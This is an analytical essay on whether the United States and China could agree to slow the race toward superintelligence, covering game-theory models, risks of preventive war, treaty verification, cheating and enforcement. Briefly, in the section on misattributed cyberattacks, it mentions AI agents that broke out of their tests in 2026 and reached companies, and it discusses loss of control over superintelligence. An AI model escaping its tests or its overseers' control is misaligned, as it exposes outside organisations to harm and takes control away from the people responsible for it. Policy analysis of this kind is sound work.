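Amodei wants to slow down without letting China catch up. In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk without sacrificing the American lead. His plan keeps export controls on chips, and he wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Anthropic makes the same case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for everyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for international cooperation when he and Amodei spoke at the United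 Nations in September.

China's government rejects calls to slow down. It sees them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance", Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told CBS News. After Amodei's remark about keeping the democracies' lead, the foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Beijing's suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would help preserve the American lead, as Amodei openly says he wants. But Beijing also sees dangers in AI. President Xi Jinping warned in June of a "loss of control" and said a month later that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, suggests that countries could agree more easily on smaller steps, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity, than on a slowdown.

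The Trump administration refuses to slow down because it thinks China would benefit. In September President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says people are already using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks and the best defence is for American developers to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Like Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, this is mainly an argument against one country stopping alone.

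Since October, Washington and Beijing have moved closer on preventing AI accidents but not on limiting AI. They had agreed in late September to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly wording, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

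Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that AI's bad elements needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

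Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes the G20 will adopt an AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

### The military dangers of an unrestricted race

A country that refuses a treaty could still lose its military advantage, because its rivals would keep improving too and at most one country can win. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush could provoke a competition that China might otherwise have avoided.

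Preventive attack is the gravest military danger short of losing control of AI. States have started wars because they feared that a rival was about to become too strong. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres over something that looks harmless would be an enormous gamble. But American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself and believed, rightly or wrongly, that a decisive advantage was at stake.

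Taiwan makes an AI race between the United States and China more dangerous. Its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. If both governments believed these chips would decide who dominated the century, each would have more reason to fight for the factories or destroy them.

A war could also begin through miscalculation. AI capability can't be counted the way aircraft and missiles can, and tests of it are often inaccurate, so two countries could each conclude that they were stronger. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its military networks, and fight a war that it would otherwise have avoided.

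Reddy worries that a government will blame a cyberattack on the wrong country. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 reached companies. If one had reached a Chinese air-defence network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have had minutes to decide whether the United States had ordered an attack. The new incident channel should help if the Americans know what their agents have done and the Chinese believe them. The two countries can have such a channel without limiting AI development, so this part of the safety gain should not be counted as a benefit of a treaty.

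Competition also pushes armies to use AI before they understand it. The long certification process that The Cipher Brief criticises exists partly to find faults, but a government that fears falling behind will want to shorten it. Faster weapons add to the pressure, because a commander who waits for a person to approve each decision may lose to one who doesn't. In the extreme case, a country could automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" that could partly automate retaliation, and Rendall and colleagues think a weaker nuclear state losing ground to its rivals might find something similar attractive. An AI in that role could misread a situation that a human officer would have understood, or an enemy could manipulate it with false data.

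A mutual limit on frontier training would remove only some of these dangers. It would weaken the motive for a preventive attack but do less about automated weapons, because armies could still connect existing models to them. The Shenzhen understanding is more relevant to those weapons, but it covers only "major" military operations, a term the two governments have yet to define.

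## When is mutual restraint in each country's interest?

A government can believe that an AI race endangers everyone and still prefer to race. Its choice depends on whether it would fare better under a mutual limit or by racing while its rival held back. Analysts can make this comparison explicit with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Two countries, two choices

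Suppose two equally matched countries each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. For illustration, suppose surviving as an equal is worth 100 to a country, winning the race 150, losing it 40, and a catastrophe 0. A catastrophe strikes both countries, whichever one causes it.

If both countries hold back, they have a 98 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so each has an expected payoff of 98. A country that races alone wins if the world survives. If both race and the world survives, each is equally likely to win or lose, for an average payoff of 95.

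In case one, the world has a 90 percent chance of surviving a lone racer and an 80 percent chance of surviving a race between the two countries. In case two, these chances are 60 and 50 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* why two racers are more dangerous than one: competition leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and it discourages developers from stopping when tests show that a model is unsafe.

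| What the countries do | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 98 each | 98 each |
| One races alone | 135 for the racer, 36 for its rival | 90 for the racer, 24 for its rival |
| Both race | 76 each | 47.5 each |

Case one is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 135 rather than 98 if the rival holds back, and 76 rather than 36 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 76 each, though each would get 98 if both held back.

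Case two is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, a country gets 98 by also holding back and only 90 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 47.5 by racing too and only 24 by holding back. Mutual restraint therefore lasts once the countries reach it, but so does a mutual race, because neither country gains by changing course on its own.

The game changes from one kind to the other when a lone racer expects no more than it would get from mutual restraint:

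150 × (1 − risk) = 98, so risk = 35 percent

A country gains by breaking away from mutual restraint if the risk is below about 35 percent, and loses if it is higher. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. It falls to 11 percent if winning is worth 110, only slightly better than equality, and rises to 67 percent if winning is worth 300. The median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts puts the risk at 10 percent, in which case mutual restraint holds only if winning is worth less than about 109. A government that shares this estimate and thinks winning is worth much more than that will therefore want to race.

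The cost of losing is not part of this equation, but it affects how much the countries must trust each other. In case two, a country should hold back only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, the country would have to be at least 82 percent sure.

### How bad would a loss of control have to be?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results that developers skimp on safety when winning matters a great deal, and that the race becomes more dangerous when there are more developers or when they know too much about their rivals' progress. A developer that knows it is slightly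 behind can see that a small sacrifice of safety could put it in front.

In the 2016 model, a catastrophe is at worst as bad as complete defeat by a rival. Roussel and colleagues let it be much worse and ask how much worse it must be before a government would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. They set the value of winning safely at 1, the value of losing safely at 0 if the winner takes everything, and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence at C. Based on expert surveys, they assume that a winner who raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one who paused has none.

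Suppose two countries are level and a racer would gain as much speed as in the paper's main scenario. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The country is indifferent between racing and pausing when:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C) = 0.50, so C = 1.6

If a loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. The lower threshold falls to about 0.8 if the countries are less certain who would win, or if the loser keeps 30 percent of what the winner gets.

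A threshold of 1.6 is low when the catastrophe is human extinction, since few people would accept an even gamble between extinction and geopolitical supremacy. But the threshold rises as the risk falls, and the paper's formula gives 2.9 at a 5 percent risk. The country that is behind is also harder to persuade. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, its threshold for joining a mutual pause drops almost to zero, while its rival's rises to 3.1. On this model, the United States should find a mutual pause easier to accept than China does.

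Under the "pause" in this model, one country still develops superintelligence, with perfect safety, and wins. The weaker country might find a real halt more attractive, because nobody would win. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper does not claim that today's governments would choose a moratorium. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay version from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the gains from racing to exceed the losses. It argues that they increasingly perceive the danger, but most of its evidence is open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, and governments kept racing after all of them.

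### What changes if a rival can respond?

In the two-country game, a country that races alone collects its prize before its rival reacts. If the rival noticed at once and joined in, the first country would get 76 instead of 135 in case one, and would have done better to keep to the agreement. A 63 percent chance of such a response is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rival firms that can respond to each other continuously, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster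 happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster in a race compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, keeping pace with safety is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

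The lower cutoff is also the point at which both firms would earn more by pacing together than by racing together. So when the firms can see each other's capabilities, they face no prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the only possible outcome only when it suits them both. The dilemma returns if they notice a rival's progress only after a delay. In the 2016 model, by contrast, information about a rival makes matters worse, because developers choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn.

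Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety knowledge advanced at nine tenths of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms would give up little growth by waiting for it. The longer countries delay restraint, the harder it becomes. If the frontier is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader prefers to keep racing, because the wait would be long and the danger would continue in the meantime.

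In this model, the leader slows down while the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both move together. For American negotiators, this is the least welcome feature of the model. Amodei wants a slower pace that preserves the democracies' lead, which this arrangement would give up. Other arrangements might preserve the lead, but the follower would need some other reason to accept staying behind permanently.

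Governments may find restraint easier than these firms do, because they have more to lose from a disaster that would kill their citizens. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they note that firms that cared about the wider harm would slow down more readily.

### Is a race self-defeating?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He expects superintelligence to give its owner complete dominance over countries without it, so he wants the United States to build it first.

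In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept his premise for the sake of argument. They assume that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a country would have to overcome three dangers to win the race.

The first danger is a preventive attack by a rival. A rival that did not understand superintelligence would have no reason to attack, but it would not be racing either. A project of this size would be hard to hide, so secrecy might not prevent an attack. A rival that expected to win might not attack, but the race would then be close, with no time to spare for safety.

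The second danger is losing control of an AI that could defeat any army, including its owner's. For one country's advantage to be decisive, its AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave researchers little time to develop new ways to control it.

The third danger is dictatorship. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, so a race meant to defend democracy could end it. Rendall and colleagues also raise this objection to Aschenbrenner's plan.

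Suppose a country has an 80 percent chance of overcoming each of the three dangers. Its chance of overcoming all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, which leaves a 49 percent risk of failure. If any failure is as bad as a catastrophe, that risk is well above the switch point in the two-country game, so the country should prefer mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will. In case two of the earlier game, a country had to be 75 percent sure that its rival would hold back. So although both games are trust dilemmas, Katzke and Futerman's would be easy to escape, while case two might not be.

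The argument works well against people who expect a decisive advantage, but it is weaker against those who expect a large, limited advantage and a moderate risk. At a 10 percent risk and a prize of 150, as in case one, racing is worthwhile even if no one expects to dominate the world. The danger of dictatorship may also fail to deter decision-makers, because they might expect to be in control.

Katzke and Futerman describe a government that would race to build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. It is 90 percent sure that it can control superintelligence, so it sees a 10 percent risk of extinction if it goes ahead. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Racing therefore seems less risky to this government, and a treaty would have to reduce the chance of China going ahead to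 below 10 percent before it preferred to stop. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could give it the necessary confidence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces developers to deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so, and it argues that this remains rational when the shared catastrophe is existential. The two-country game shows how this can happen. A worse catastrophe discourages countries from starting a race much more than it encourages them to leave one. If a catastrophe in case two scores −100 instead of 0, mutual restraint gains 38 points relative to racing alone. But leaving a mutual race gains only 10 points relative to staying in it, because the rival would still be endangering both countries.

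### What if leaders disagree about the risk?

Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe that racing is dangerous enough. Suppose one government puts the risk of racing alone at 50 percent and the other puts it at 10 percent. The more worried government expects a payoff of only 75 from racing alone, so it would keep an agreement. The more optimistic one expects 135 and would break it. If the worried government foresees this, it will probably race too, to avoid being left behind, so the optimistic government's choice determines the outcome for both.

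It isn't obvious which government would be more willing to keep an agreement. Xi has sounded more worried about AI than Trump. Public statements are poor evidence of private beliefs, but they affect what the other side expects. The two governments may also value winning differently. One reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* objected that China mostly wants to spread cheap models and put AI into factories, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. If winning is worth only 110 to China, it would keep an agreement once the risk passed 11 percent, while an American government that valued winning at 150 would still want to race.

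MIRI's researchers think this disagreement would disappear if leaders understood the problem. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that people who expect countries to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. A leader who thought superintelligence meant certain death would have no reason to build it. This is true, but the argument assumes that governments will become nearly certain of the danger, and most surveyed researchers are not. For governments that remain unconvinced, the website proposes threats from a coalition of major powers. In the two-country game, a leader who sees a 5 percent risk expects 142.5 from racing alone, so the coalition would have to threaten a penalty of at least 45 points to deter that leader.

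Two cautious governments could still race if each thought the other was reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models this with firms that would prefer to stop if their rivals did, but suspect that a rival may never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is high, two such firms will almost certainly stop. The paper opens with an example from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He replied "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said it would be very hard to enforce, and no pause followed.

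### Companies and third countries

A country's AI policy results partly from competition among its own companies. Several developers have adopted voluntary safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects that reaching AGI will do it more harm than good. A firm that withdrew would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so each firm stays in and hopes to win. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, the model also shows that a firm can sometimes slow its competitors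 by credibly committing to go more slowly itself. This would help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending heavily on the race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by a single laboratory. In his model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to complete the final stage of development, which ends with AI that outperforms top experts. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopted the slower pace, its rivals would also slow down, but not by as much.

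Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for commercial leadership. The rest arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others. The 65 percent figure is an estimate that depends on two assumptions. Gan takes the 75 percent risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories devote half their compute to research on new capabilities. If the risk at full speed is instead 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. In both cases, a binding common rule reduces risk much more than one company's promise. Gan also argues that the White House Accord, the safety agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

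A government can impose such a rule on its own companies, which ends the contest among them but not the contest with other countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that some domestic limits lower the leading country's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world. These limits slow the leader at a late stage, so its rival draws level when AI is most dangerous, and two countries then work with very dangerous systems instead of one. Each country gains if both pause, although a mutual race remains stable in this model too.

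Third countries can make a stable agreement unstable. Suppose the United States and China are in case two and both hold back, but a third country might race and win. If it does, each of them gets 24, the same as any country that loses to a lone racer. This risk lowers the value of mutual restraint below 98. Once the chance of a third racer passes 11 percent, restraint is worth less than the 90 that either could get by racing alone, so each has a reason to break the agreement even if it trusts the other completely.

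This assumes that the country breaking the agreement would finish before the third country, and that the United States and China had no other way to deal with the third country. They could instead work together to stop it. If this kept the other dangers at 2 percent, each would still expect 98 points, so each could lose up to 8 points in stopping the third country and do no worse than by racing.

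## What do verification, enforcement and cheating cost?

Mutual restraint lasts only if each country expects to learn of cheating in time to respond. Inspectors could give countries that confidence, and their wages would be a small burden compared with the secrets they might carry away, the violations they might miss, and the force that states might use against a country that cheats.

### What would inspectors have to see?

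Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Under MIRI's draft, each country would submit a register of every cluster above the 16-chip limit and update it every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and it could not scrap broken ones without supervision, because a chip reported as destroyed might be running somewhere else. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors.

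Smaller hidden clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. To enforce a limit of 16 H100s, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers.

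Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so one method is to connect them with cables too slow for a large training run. Inspectors could also ask operators to declare what their chips have run, then rerun some of the work to check that the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is optimistic about classifying a chip's work from its power use and its communication with other chips. But it is still unclear which signals to measure, and how much inspectors could see without a serious risk of leaks.

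Finally, inspectors would have to monitor researchers' work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview and track that many people. A handful of researchers developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

If a country suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. However, the treaty's council would have to approve the request, so on a plain reading the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the accuser would still have to decide what to do without proof.

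### How much would monitoring cost?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total direct cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the equipment for monitoring chip activity only as potentially "somewhat expensive". The equipment would take months to years to mass-produce but probably would not require substantially new technology.

A rough calculation suggests that the inspectors themselves would be affordable. If there were 2,000 declared sites with ten inspectors each, and each inspector cost $300,000 a year, they would cost $6 billion a year in total. That is less than 1 percent of the $805 billion that Morgan Stanley expects five technology companies to invest in 2026.

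Restrictions on how chips operate could cost far more. If slower cables and interruptions made $805 billion of new equipment 10 percent less useful, they would waste about $80 billion. This loss would probably be largest in the first years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously, or operators would have to switch the chips off.

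*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter system. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. This would protect trade secrets better, but it depends on remote monitoring that chip owners could not bypass, and Scher and colleagues think owners could bypass today's systems. The proposal also treats inspections as a long-term goal. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, agreed on its model for inspections thirteen years after it was founded. A similar delay would be too long for an AI treaty if superintelligence is three years away.

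### When inspections reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same access can show a rival how to attack the monitored state or where its forces are weak. Money is seldom the obstacle, as the paper notes that inspection budgets are typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war.

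In their model, a state complies if cheating puts more at risk than it promises to gain. In simplified form:

chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ expected net gain from cheating

Suppose the reward for complying is worth 20 to a state and the expected net gain from cheating is 8. Inspectors then need at least a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation. If the most intrusive inspections the state can safely allow would give them only a 25 percent chance, no agreement will work, even though both sides would be better off with one than with an arms race.

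After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons programme to hide but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts about Iraq's weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspectors entering shipyards.

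Like battleships, the largest data centres are hard to hide. But satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, so an AI treaty needs inspectors inside. Those inspectors might learn which military agencies use the chips, or help steal a model's files. The United States has more to lose from such theft because its models are better. China might worry more about the register of chip clusters, which would also serve as a list of targets if the treaty allowed states to bomb data centres.

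MIRI's draft treaty would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. This would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept but would also make military data centres the best place to cheat.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

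In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected a weapons accident could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

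An AI project of that size would be harder to hide, because it would need a lot of electricity and chips from a few suppliers. But it could be disguised in a similar way, since chips that run a chatbot can also help train its successor, just as equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. The case also supports MIRI's proposal to offer asylum to whistleblowers, because one insider revealed what years of outside intelligence had not.

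### The expected cost of cheating

The expected cost of an attempt to cheat is:

chance of going undetected × loss if it does

"Undetected" here means that nobody finds the violation in time to stop it. The Soviet programme was very likely to go undetected, but it did less harm to other countries than its size suggests, because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. A secret superintelligence project could do far more harm, so even a small chance of missing it matters.

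Suppose a secret project has a 10 percent chance of going undetected and would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Each attempt raises that probability by 2 points on average. If there is a one-in-four chance that some country tries, the average increase is half a point. This increase is part of the harm from a failed treaty, so it should not be subtracted from an estimate that already includes that harm.

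Inspectors can also reduce this cost by deterring cheating. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that a pact should instead make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. This standard is easier to meet, but it protects a country only against rivals that correctly judge their chances of getting caught.

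### Why monitoring gets harder

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

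Large secret projects would become harder to find too. One that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Intelligence agencies can probably find a project with 10,000 chips, but they might easily miss one with 120.

This is the main reason MIRI's draft restricts research as well as hardware. If the ban slowed the improvement to 20 percent a year, the 16-chip limit would still have to fall to between two and three chips after ten years to remain as strict. A single discovery could undo much of the slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

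### An agreement with a clock

Monitoring can become harder even if algorithms stop improving, because countries keep acquiring chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. His numbers are for a scenario and are not measurements of the United States or China.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying provides 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

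In a mutual pause, neither country advances and the gap stays the same. But each country's compute still doubles every six months, so a follower that began to cheat after 24 months would have 16 times as much as at the start. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so the follower's own research would be four times as fast, though its copying would be no faster. It would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover a secret project would therefore be good enough at the start of the pause but not a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

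Gan then asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. He gives each country 2.5 points for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if inspectors catch it in time. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating is no better than complying when:

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5, so p = 32 percent

Inspectors need this 32 percent chance of finding a secret project before the follower catches up. The less time they have, the more intensively they must search. Either country will give up at most 1.5 points, which is what it gains from mutual restraint compared with a race.

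| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, in points | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer choose to keep the agreement. This date is sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for any agreement at the baseline cost.

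Even while the agreement lasts, it provides less security than the word "deterrence" suggests, because a country that cheats has a 32 percent chance of getting caught and a 68 percent chance of success. By Gan's formula, reducing the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost about 5.2 points, more than three times what either country would pay.

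In the scenario, the chance of a catastrophic AI failure or loss of control is 80 percent if both countries race and 6.7 percent if they first pause for 24 months and continue safety research. But reaching 6.7 percent requires both countries to comply for five months longer than the baseline agreement can last. Both figures apply only if the danger ends when the first country completes its programme. If the second country completes its programme too, the risk is 99 percent with a race and 79 percent with the pause.

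The risks in this comparison are also more extreme than those behind the month-18.9 date, which assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and 10 percent under mutual restraint. With the scenario's own risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its programme, so threatening to restart would not deter cheating.

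Negotiators shouldn't rely on any of these dates, but the mechanism is more convincing because it depends only on a growing supply of chips. MIRI's draft addresses it by allowing limits on chip production. However, Gan's model leaves out the security risks of inspections, which would probably make agreements harder to sustain.

### Enforcement by force

MIRI's draft treats sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. A state that attacked an AI project would publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other parties would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. Sanctions would normally come first, but they may not be enough. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.

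States have used sabotage and bombing to slow nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do. If either bombed the other's data centres, it could not rely on the other's peacetime promise not to retaliate. Each can more credibly threaten to resume the AI race than to attack. Force is more plausible against a weaker state, although that state might have a nuclear-armed ally.

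A small risk of nuclear war could outweigh the whole cost of inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty creates a 5 percent chance of a strike on a nuclear-armed country, and that such a strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people:

5% × 2% × 500 million = 500,000 expected deaths

At $10 million per life, this is a cost of $5 trillion. A treaty might also prevent wars by removing the motive to attack a rival that is close to superintelligence, so the net effect could be smaller or even favourable. But supporters who count the wars prevented should also count the wars that enforcement might start.

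False alarms add to the danger, and neither Gan's model nor Coe and Vaynman's includes them. If each of 2,000 sites had a 1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm each year, there would be about 20 a year. With one real violation every ten years, inspectors would face roughly 200 false alarms for each real violation. They could resolve most alarms with a visit. The dangerous ones would be at military sites, where a country has innocent reasons to keep inspectors out.

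### Privacy and free research

Monitoring would also threaten the privacy of people who have nothing to do with AI development. Inspectors could examine the data for any training run that needed approval, and these data might include medical records, bank details and trade secrets. MIRI's draft would require inspectors' access to be logged and forbid them to take copies away. These safeguards would reduce the risk of leaks, but people would still have to trust officials from two rival governments with their records.

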